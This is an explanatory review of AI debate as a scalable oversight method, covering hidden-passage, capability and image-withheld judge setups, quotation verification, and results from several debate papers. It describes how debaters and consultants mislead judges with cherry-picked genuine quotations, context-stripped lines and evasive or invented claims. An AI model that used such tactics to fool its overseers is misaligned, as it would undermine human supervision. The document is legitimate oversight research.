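# Debates about images before a judge who cannot see them

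## Debate as an oversight method, and what it means for a judge to lack the image

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either of them reads the exchange and picks an answer. In some tests of the method, the question is about a picture that only the debaters can see. *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) illustrates this design with a photograph of people in a boat on a canal and the question of whether the blue umbrella is under the black umbrella. Two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, disagree about the answer. Each describes the photograph and argues for its answer, and a language model that accepts only text decides between them.

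The judge can check whether a debater's argument contradicts that debater's own description, and whether the argument supports the answer. But suppose one debater writes that the blue umbrella is directly below the black one, and the other writes that the two are side by side. Both claims are coherent and plausible, and the judge cannot look at the image to check them.

### Why researchers use questions with known answers

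Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) aims for supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Developers already train models on human feedback. If the people giving the feedback cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training will reward both.

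Such methods are hard to test because a supervisor who cannot judge the model's work cannot tell whether the method succeeded, and neither can an observer who knows no more. Bowman and colleagues build on a workaround that Cotra proposed in 2021, called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who only check the results at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then grade the result.

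Bowman and colleagues simplify the scheme by replacing the specialists with an answer key. The researcher takes a multiple-choice dataset, hides the key from the judge and counts how often the judge chooses the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also replace the human non-specialists with language models, which are cheaper and faster. However, an answer key doesn't show how good the supervision could have been with an expert in charge, and a language model may be misled by different arguments than a person would.

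### Debate, consultancy and roles

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to maximize its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

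"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a choice of vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider everything that matters about the two places, because the debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a statement the judge can assess unaided.

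The same point can be stated mathematically. Let H be a judge with limited computing power and q the question. Alone, the judge computes H(q). If a helper offers a statement x, the judge can recognize a right answer whenever some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent can then offer a reply y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement that survives every reply. Irving and colleagues show that with enough such turns and perfect play, a judge restricted to polynomial time (computation whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the question) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. For example, to count the primes below some huge number, Alice states a total and a subtotal for the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this on the disputed half until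 one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

This setup assumes that the judge has the question, q. If q includes a photograph that the judge does not have, the debate can still narrow to a single point, but the judge may be unable to check it. Irving and colleagues recognized a version of this problem. For questions too large to show a person, such as one about a 10-gigapixel image of the sky, they let the agents reveal small regions, and they add that "debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." They note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists as an open question whether the central claim about lying holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements."

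Experiments with language models use a simpler protocol. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debate runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both debaters see the arguments from earlier rounds and write their next ones simultaneously. The judge reads the full transcript at the end. Khan and colleagues prompt existing models to play these roles, whereas Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses debate for training.

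Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues explain this choice as a worst case of training on human feedback, where the raters cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also concede that it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

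A consultant or debater told which answer to defend has an assigned role. Assigning roles guarantees that somebody argues for a wrong answer, which is when an overseer most needs to judge correctly. But models trained to be honest may concede rather than defend a false answer, and Khan and colleagues warn that such concessions inflate the judge's score.

In a sincere role, each model defends the answer it gave on its own. Adhikari and Lapata use sincere roles, partly because role-play becomes unwieldy when a question has more than two options. Their debates can therefore cover only the questions on which the two models gave different answers, called the disagreement set. When there are several options, both debaters may be wrong. A sincere debater on the wrong side has usually misread the image or reasoned badly, so the judge faces mistakes more than deliberate deception. Kenton and colleagues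 also test a hybrid they call open debate, in which one debater defends its own choice and the other must argue the opposite side.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer that the dataset marks as correct. For debate, Khan and colleagues compute it over matches between two copies of the same model. For consultancy with assigned roles they take an average:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when it defends the wrong one)

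A judge that believes every consultant therefore scores 50 percent. With sincere roles, the same judge would score whatever the consultant scores by itself, which could be 80 percent. A consultancy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the consultant got its answer. The score from guessing also depends on the number of options. Kenton and colleagues reduced each question to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so guessing gives 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for four options.

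### MMMU

Oversight researchers have turned to a benchmark called MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) for questions with pictures. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) assembled its 11,550 college-level questions with the help of about 50 students, who drew on textbooks, lecture materials and online sources. The questions span 30 subjects, from art and design to engineering, and 30 types of image, including photographs, paintings, chemical structures, sheet music and medical images. About 94 percent are multiple choice. Yue and colleagues left out subjects such as law and linguistics because they could not find enough questions with relevant images, and discarded roughly a tenth of the collected problems as too easy.

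One question that Adhikari and Lapata reprint shows a painting and asks which of four features it does not exhibit. The options are hierarchical scale, a graphic representation of horror and despair, a sense of immediacy and drama, and sharply contrasting light and shade. The answer is hierarchical scale, which means drawing important figures larger. Answering requires seeing the painting and knowing some art history, since a person who does not know the term cannot tell whether it applies.

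MMMU is attractive largely because its answer key makes scoring automatic, its material is hard enough that a judge could plausibly know less than the debaters, and its pictures add a kind of evidence that text benchmarks lack. It also includes written explanations for 2,035 of its questions. Kenton and colleagues used only those questions so that debaters in a later version could extract passages from the explanations.

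MMMU questions vary in how much they depend on their images, though. Another question asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulfur and 14 nitrogen atoms. Anyone who remembers that saccharin is C₇H₅NO₃S can work out the answer, four, without seeing the picture.

### Three gaps between debaters and judge

An oversight experiment must put the judge at some disadvantage to the debaters. With a hidden-passage gap, the debaters read a text that the judge does not get. For example, Irving and colleagues give the question "Should we interview Eve?", which comes with a résumé. If only the debaters have the résumé, the judge depends on them for its contents, but they can quote it and software can check the quotation against the original. In a milder form of this gap, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30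 minutes to read.

With a modality gap, the debaters receive an image and the judge does not, as in the umbrella question. The judge instead gets an image description, which is a debater's own account of what the picture shows, and cannot compare it with the image.

In a capability gap, the judge has the same inputs as the debaters but is less skilled or less knowledgeable. For example, Kenton and colleagues use PrOntoQA, a dataset of artificial logic puzzles in which the judge reads a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat" and decides whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. The judge can see all the premises, so a weak judge fails by not following the deduction. A good debater can help by pointing to the step that went wrong, which the judge can then reread.

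Researchers disagree about which gap between debaters and judge makes the better test. Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should not rely only on hiding information. Khan and colleagues recommend hiding information for practical reasons. A judge that knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer for itself, while a judge without the story has to use what the debaters provide. The experimenter can also use the strongest available model as the judge, so the judge is less likely to fail because it follows arguments badly.

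The modality gap fits Khan and colleagues' category of information asymmetry, but it lacks the quotation check that made their version workable. Not all multimodal debates have this gap. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates on MMMU, they gave the image to both the judge and the debaters, and they named "different modality access" as a direction for future work.

### Two ways to make a judge blind

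Adhikari and Lapata chose a language model with no image input, Qwen32B, as the judge to represent a supervisor without expertise in visual tasks. An experimenter could instead use a judge that can read images and withhold the image from it. Khan and colleagues describe the same arrangement for text, in which every participant is the same model and only the judge lacks the story.

Withholding the image from a judge that can process images gives better experimental control than using a text-only judge, because the experimenter can rerun the same judge with the image and measure how much the image helps. If a text-only judge is a different model from the debaters, it may also reason better or worse than they do, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lacking the image from the difference in reasoning ability.

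The two judges represent different kinds of supervisor. A model with no image input resembles a person overseeing a system that works on sensor data no person can read. For example, a system might monitor a turbine through thousands of vibration channels and report that a bearing is about to fail. Giving the supervisor the raw recordings would not help. The supervisor may be in a worse position than the model, though. A language model was trained on many descriptions of boats and umbrellas and can predict fairly well what such scenes look like, while the turbine's supervisor may have no comparable sense of what is plausible.

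A model that could read an image but is not shown it resembles a supervisor who could look but does not, because there is too much footage or because the scans are confidential. The 10-gigapixel picture of the sky is an example of this case. Such a supervisor could often ask to see one small region, and a debater who expects that has a reason to be careful. An experiment that allows no spot checks of the image probably understates what this supervisor could do.

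*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) notes that multimodal judges can answer from the text alone even when they receive the image, and defines verdict grounding as the causal effect of the image's content on the judge's decision. To measure it, a researcher alters the image, keeps the text fixed and sees whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image but failed to perceive the alteration. So when an experimenter restores the image to find out what a blind judge was missing, the gain in accuracy depends on how well that judge uses images, and may greatly understate the useful information in the image.

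## The hidden-passage design, in which quotations are verified

Most debates with a hidden passage use QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction short stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, because their human judges were unlikely to have read them. A typical story is about 7,000 tokens long, or roughly 5,000 words.

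Crowdworkers who had read a whole story wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if everyone with unlimited time got it right and found it unambiguous, and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds got it right. Of the four answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators considered the best distractor.

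This filtering leaves questions that can be answered from the story but not from a quick skim. It also gives the debater on the wrong side evidence to quote, since a long story usually has a few lines that seem to support the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had trouble with datasets where the wrong answer was plainly wrong, because the model defending it often gave up.

### How software checks a quotation

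Both debaters receive the full story. The judge receives the question, the two answers and the transcript. To quote the story, a debater puts the words between a pair of tags. A program then removes punctuation and capitalization from both the quotation and the story, and searches the story for an exact match. The transcript shows the quotation in tags that mark it as verified if the program finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. The program doesn't check words in ordinary quotation marks, which also count as unverified.

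The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. The debaters know this, and their instructions encourage them to point out when an opponent has offered no quotations.

In one of the stories, a man named Gorb claims to come from another planet. A debater arguing that the narrator has no admiration for Gorb cites the narrator's line "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." The program can confirm that the line is in the story, but the judge has to decide whether it expresses contempt, as the debater claims.

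The program also rejects some honest quotations. Kenton and colleagues, who used nearly the same tool, reproduce a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. One debater used an ellipsis to shorten a genuine passage from the hidden text, an encyclopedia article, and the program marked the quotation unverified because that exact string was not in the article. But requiring an exact match also prevents invented words from being verified, which is the protection the judge needs most.

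The marks help only if the judge uses them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite the instructions, so they revised the judge's prompt to reduce this.

### Accuracy with and without the story

Earlier debates on QuALITY gave little reason for optimism about AI debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues, one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly help judges, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found a benefit with human debaters but not with GPT-4.

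Khan and colleagues published a more favorable result in February 2024. Their debates ran for three rounds. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument under either protocol. GPT-4-Turbo served as both debater and consultant. It wrote 16 candidate arguments for each turn, and another instance of the model, without access to the story, chose the one it rated most persuasive. Model judges read every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because they tended to favor the answer in one position. In the final human test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

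| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

With two possible answers, 48 percent is about what guessing would give, so GPT-4-Turbo could tell almost nothing from the question alone. Khan and colleagues measure how much of the missing accuracy a protocol restores:

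gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − question-only accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − question-only accuracy)

For the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the table, debate recovers about 62 percent of the gap and consultancy about 13 percent. Khan and colleagues report 60 percent for debate on a larger set of 400 questions.

The human figures are harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues did not have people judge with access to the story, and they expected such people to score higher on their questions than the 89 percent that QuALITY's own annotators scored on a less strictly filtered set. The 60 percent comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Debate recovered nearly the whole gap if people with the story would score 89 percent, but only 70 percent of it if they would score 100 percent.

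Human judges' confidence was also a useful guide to whether they were right. In debates where the judge could not ask questions, discarding every judgment made with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 percent of those.

Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy partly reflects how badly this judge handles a one-sided case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that GPT-4-Turbo sided with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, and when consultants are assigned which answer to defend, a judge that always agreed with them would score only 50 percent. Debate's 28-point lead over the question-only score is better evidence that the transcripts contained useful information.

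Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill by using weaker models and changing the number of candidate arguments. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won when arguing both sides of the same questions. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

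Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* later reran the published code for about $60. It used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, asked 40 questions per protocol, and did not select among candidate arguments. The judge got 40 percent right from the question alone, 82.5 percent with debate and 85 percent with the story. With a consultant, it got 97.5 percent right when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5 percent when the consultant defended the wrong one, which averages to 65 percent. Fleming's table gives the average as 57.5 percent, which does not match those two figures. The judge sided with the consultant in 66 of 80 cases.

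Fleming's result makes it less likely that debate's advantage came from the selection of persuasive arguments. But the sample is small, and the results for debate and for reading the story differ by a single question. Fleming also used the original code and the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, which is far behind the models of 2026, so the rerun doesn't show how debate would work with newer models. A stronger judge would probably weigh evidence better, but a stronger debater might also be better at choosing misleading quotations, so it is unclear how the percentages would change.

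Debate helped much less when there was no hidden text. In preliminary tests, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate questions from ordinary benchmarks before a GPT-4 judge, and the judge usually did worse than when it answered directly. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from hearing GPT-4 debaters either. These tests used 2023 models, but they suggest that the large gains on QuALITY depended on the judge needing facts that the debaters could supply.

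### Quotations against arguments

Khan and colleagues tested which part of the transcript helped the judge. In one version the debaters could only quote the story, in a second they could only write arguments, and in a third they could do both, as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge.

Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy. Without quotations, a debater on the wrong side can lie more easily. Adding arguments to quotations helps the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment anyway, because people find them natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

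Kenton and colleagues conclude that checking quotations contributed more to the judge's accuracy than argument did. They see this as a drawback of the design because people supervising superhuman systems may have no comparable tool.

The ablation supports most of that conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking the quotations. Moving from arguments to quotations gives the judge both pieces of the story and a guarantee that they are genuine. Separating these effects would require a version in which debaters quote freely and no program marks the quotations. The result also doesn't show that competition is useless, because in the quotations-only debate two opposed models still search the story for evidence, and each can supply what the other leaves out.

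The arguments-only version, which had the lowest accuracy, is the closest comparison to a debate about an image that the judge cannot see. Khan and colleagues limit their claims accordingly, warning that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Other texts and weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether the QuALITY result held for other texts and other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Besides QuALITY, they used two datasets that put the judge in rather different positions.

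BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, such as the one about the cystic duct. A language model may already know the answer, so hiding the article handicaps it less than hiding an obscure story would.

GPQA-extractive is based on GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For the hidden article, Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The debater on the wrong side therefore had to quote from a text that supported the other side. This makes GPQA-extractive a better test of whether debaters can convey specialist knowledge to the judge through quotations than of whether the judge can resist a well-supported false answer.

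Across the three datasets combined, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the article. Gemma 7B did no better with a debate than with the question alone, and Kenton and colleagues suspect it was too weak to learn much from the transcripts. A judge gains little from verified quotations if it cannot work out what follows from them. The significance tests pool the datasets, so they do not establish a gain on each one.

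All four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Even a weak model used the information better this way than by following a debate between stronger models. Debate is worth using here only if the judge can't read the source, or if reading it would take too many resources.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it believes. The stronger model, acting as consultant, chose correctly 88 percent of the time on the three text datasets, so even a judge that always agreed would do well. Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, where an opponent argues against the model's choice. But when the model had chosen wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. A supervisor who mostly wants to catch the model's mistakes might reasonably prefer debate despite its lower overall accuracy.

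### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, from later in 2024, tests whether training a model to win makes its debates more informative. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human judgments of earlier debates and consultancies.

The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side, played out the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. They trained the model to prefer the speech that led to greater confidence. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

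On 433 QuALITY questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the one trained only by imitation. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant in the same way produced no gain.

Training also changed how much the two models quoted. The debater's speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words after training. The trained consultant quoted 70 percent less than before, though this change was barely significant, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The researchers suggest that a debater, unlike a consultant, has a reason to find evidence, because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside an opponent's well-supported one.

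They also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate case for each answer, and the researchers combine the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Averaged over the stages of training, judge accuracy was:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary consultancy | 68% |
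| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between ordinary consultancy and debate therefore appear before anyone can reply to an opponent. Single-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, were also about as accurate as two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant loss when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

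On QuALITY, most of the benefit seems to come from the judge seeing quoted evidence for both answers. This fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relied on debaters exposing each other's errors. But an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at rebuttal, or the judge may not know how to use a good rebuttal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a genuine quotation can leave out

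An exact match shows that the words are in the source, but not that they support the debater's conclusion. In the cystic duct debate, both sides cited the same sentence about how the cystic duct and the common hepatic duct join to form the common bile duct. One debater argued from this that the cystic duct is the same thing as the common bile duct. The judge has the sentence and can tell that this inference is bad.

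The problem is harder when the meaning depends on missing context. One debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* is about whether a family is traveling through space as missionaries who want to colonize planets or because they see a chance to make money. The debater arguing for the missionary answer quotes a character who looks forward to building a community and having many babies. The other quotes the grandfather boasting that he made a hundred million dollars. Each calls the quotation an explicit statement of the family's motive. A judge without the surrounding pages can see that neither line gives a reason for the journey, but cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

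The first debater adds that the story mentions no financial motive. No quotation could prove this, but the opponent could disprove it by finding and quoting a single line that mentions one.

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong human judgments in their final test and could assign more than one cause to each. Judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies, and in 74 percent of those errors they had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted genuine lines that fit its case and avoided the ones that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and often got none, as they would have if the consultant were right and no such evidence existed.

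Judges were wrong in 12 percent of debates. In 67 percent of those cases, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26 percent, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all, and in 14 percent it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. Better debaters could fix the poor choice of quotations. The program could also show the judge a few sentences on either side of each quotation. This would expose some lines taken out of context, but it would not reveal a decisive line ten pages away that neither debater had mentioned.

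## MMMU with a judge that also sees the image

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates about images, using questions from MMMU. The judge received the same images as the debaters, so this experiment did not test a judge that cannot see them.

Kenton and colleagues state in their methods section that the judge, debaters and consultants can all view the image, "without information asymmetry". The judge's prompt is consistent with this, since they added a line after the question announcing an attached image, followed by the image. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because they write there that they extend earlier work to "multimodal reasoning asymmetries", which sounds as though one side had the picture and the other did not.

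Kenton and colleagues did not want to rely only on hiding information, so they aimed for judges that had the same material as the debaters but were less capable. They could not arrange this on MMMU because three of their four judges (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro they used) accepted only text. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore had to be the judge as well as the debater and the consultant, so the test had no modality gap or capability gap.

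### How the debates ran

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each of their nine tasks. The MMMU sample came from the 2,035 questions with written explanations. One two-option example asks which of the two things in a picture are harmful to potatoes, with the options "left one is" and "both are". In this experiment the judge could look at the picture to see what is on the left.

The debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per debater in each. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four candidate arguments for every turn and picked the one it found most persuasive. In the comparison condition, the same model answered the question from the image and the two options, without any arguments.

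The debaters had one advantage over the judge: they could reason privately in writing before composing an argument, while the judge had to answer immediately, with or without a debate. A debate could have helped by supplying reasoning that the judge had not done, even though the debaters and the judge were the same model looking at the same image.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Kenton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between debate and direct answering on MMMU (p = 0.11). They report the accuracies only in charts.

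The p-value comes from a paired permutation test, which uses the judge's result on each question under both protocols. A program randomly swaps the two results on some of the questions, recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled datasets in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. A value of 0.11 means a difference at least this large would occur about 11 percent of the time if the protocols were interchangeable.

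That is weak evidence of a difference, but it does not show that the protocols are equally good. With 128 questions, an accuracy of around 70 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points either way. Comparing the protocols question by question reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a real difference of 5 points could still easily go undetected.

The consultancy result is less clear, because the paper makes conflicting statements about it. In the main text, Kenton and colleagues write that consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols on multimodal questions. In Appendix A, they write that debate and consultancy differ with a low p-value, "though not for the multimodal case", and note that this case has only one task. Both statements also appear in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The p-value for this comparison belongs to a chart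 in the same appendix and is not given in the text. Kenton and colleagues did not release their code with the paper, so readers cannot simply rerun the test.

The two statements conflict only about debate and consultancy. Nothing in the appendix contradicts the claim that consultancy was worse than direct answering. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, but the judge could have ignored the consultant and answered from the image. If the judge's accuracy fell anyway, the consultant talked it out of some answers it would have got right alone, so having the image did not fully protect it from a one-sided argument.

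The headline claim that debate beats consultancy "across all tasks" is therefore uncertain for MMMU. Debate may well have been ahead, but the paper does not consistently show that the lead was larger than chance would produce.

### When the model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also report results for open consultancy and open debate, in which a model defends the answer it prefers. For these results, they reused the existing conversations, keeping the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. In debates, they labeled the debater with the matching answer the protagonist.

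The model's preferred answer was correct on 71 percent of the multimodal questions, compared with 84 percent of the text questions that have no hidden article. Guessing would give 50 percent. Since the judge on MMMU was the same model, its accuracy when answering directly should also be close to 71 percent.

This also changes what the open protocols test, because on MMMU the protagonist defends the answer the judge would probably have given anyway. A judge that always agreed with the protagonist would be right about 71 percent of the time, but it would never correct a mistake.

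On multimodal questions, the judge's overall accuracy was roughly the same in open debate and open consultancy. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, as it was on the hidden-article questions, but somewhat worse at accepting a correct one.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose the protagonist is right on 71 questions out of 100 and wrong on 29. If the opponent persuades the judge to reject 12 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, the score is still 71. Kenton and colleagues say that catching the stronger model's errors may be the most important ability for oversight, because a judge that approves those errors would reinforce them in training. By that standard, open debate did better, although on MMMU there was no stronger model and the judge was catching errors it was itself inclined to make.

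Judges were also less accurate when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. Another, more direct explanation on MMMU is that the judge and the consultant probably misread the same pictures in the same way.

### Text questions where the judge has everything

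The MMMU experiment used only one judge, so its results don't show whether a weaker judge with the same inputs would have gained more from debate. The closest evidence comes from what Kenton and colleagues call closed questions, which have no article hidden from the judge. These cover general academic knowledge, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and very hard science. Gemini 1.5 Pro was again the debater, but all four judges could take part.

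| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Debate increased accuracy compared with consultancy on these questions. But the comparison with direct answering matters more, because it shows whether listening to the debaters helps the judge. Kenton and colleagues discount Gemma 7B because it was too weak, and Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was judging copies of itself. They regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate gave these two a small benefit or none.

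Even the small benefit is doubtful, because testing four judges gives four chances of a lucky result. A standard correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125, and GPT-3.5's was 0.037.

These results contrast with those from debates about hidden articles, where debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. A judge that sees the whole question can gain only from better reasoning or knowledge, and it has to recognize that the reasoning is better.

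Kenton and colleagues looked at 24 closed-question debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the error came directly from the judge's faulty logic, even though the judge had all the premises and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Six were ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side found a reading that suited its answer. In two cases the judge considered only part of the question, in two the honest debater argued poorly, and in one the judge made a logical error. The last case could not be decided without verified information from outside the debate. A judge who cannot see the photograph has the same problem with the umbrella question.

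Judges without verified evidence can sometimes detect a false claim from how a debater or consultant defends it. In one TruthfulQA consultancy, the consultant claimed that an AI had first beaten a professional at Go in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant eventually named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and retreated to a vaguer claim about the 1990s. The judge rejected its answer. This method depends on the consultant being evasive, though, and a model that invented a plausible name and date might have persuaded the judge.

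Debate may also have done poorly for a reason unrelated to images. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training makes models good at answering questions directly, because users ask questions and benchmarks score the answers, while judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. They propose training judges on debates to see whether accuracy improves. If they are right, the MMMU result partly reflects how little Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained to judge debates.

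### A comparison condition for a blind judge

Kenton and colleagues left unequal access to the image for future work. Adhikari and Lapata later withheld the image from the judge, but they also used a different judge and sincere roles. Comparing the two papers' accuracies would therefore not isolate the effect of withholding the image.

The MMMU design is still useful as half of a larger experiment. A researcher could use one model that accepts images as the judge, keep the questions and debaters fixed, and measure the judge's accuracy in four conditions:

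| | No debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the image | Tested by Kenton and colleagues | Tested by Kenton and colleagues |
| Judge does not see the image | Missing | Missing |

The bottom row would show how much a judge learns from a debate when it can't see the image, but readers need the top row to interpret that number. Suppose a blind judge scored 65 percent after reading debates. If the same judge scored 71 percent with the image and the same debates, most of its errors would have causes other than the missing image, such as questions too hard for the models or arguments it followed poorly. If it scored 90 percent with the image, the missing image would be the main problem.

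The top row's 71 percent is also the upper limit for calculating the gap recovered. If a judge without the image does at least as well as guessing, the gap between its accuracy with and without the image is at most about 21 points. Debate might recover half of that, or about 10 points, which is barely more than the margin of error on 128 questions. A blind-judge test would therefore need many more questions, or questions that the judge can nearly always answer when it has the image. The upper limit would also have to be measured again for any newer judge, since the 71 percent comes from a 2024 model.

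The debaters' skill should matter more in the bottom row, judging by the text tasks. Kenton and colleagues gave debaters Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses. When the article was hidden from the judge, judgments were more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. On closed questions, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who cannot get the information themselves depend more on the debaters. That would also apply to a judge who cannot see the image, but the debaters in the hidden-article tests could back their claims with verified quotations.

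The top row needs one more check, because a judge that has the image may not use it. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues describe a failure in which a judge with the image does not penalize a response that contradicts it. Kenton and colleagues did not report a test for this. A researcher could add one by having a debater make a plainly false claim about the picture, such as the wrong number of people in a boat, and counting how often the judge rejects it.

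## Sighted debaters and a text-only judge on MMMU, MME and MathVista

In Adhikari and Lapata's debates, only the debaters see the image. They are four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge, Qwen32B, is a text-only model with about 32 billion parameters, distilled from the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models. It probably reasons better than any of the debaters.

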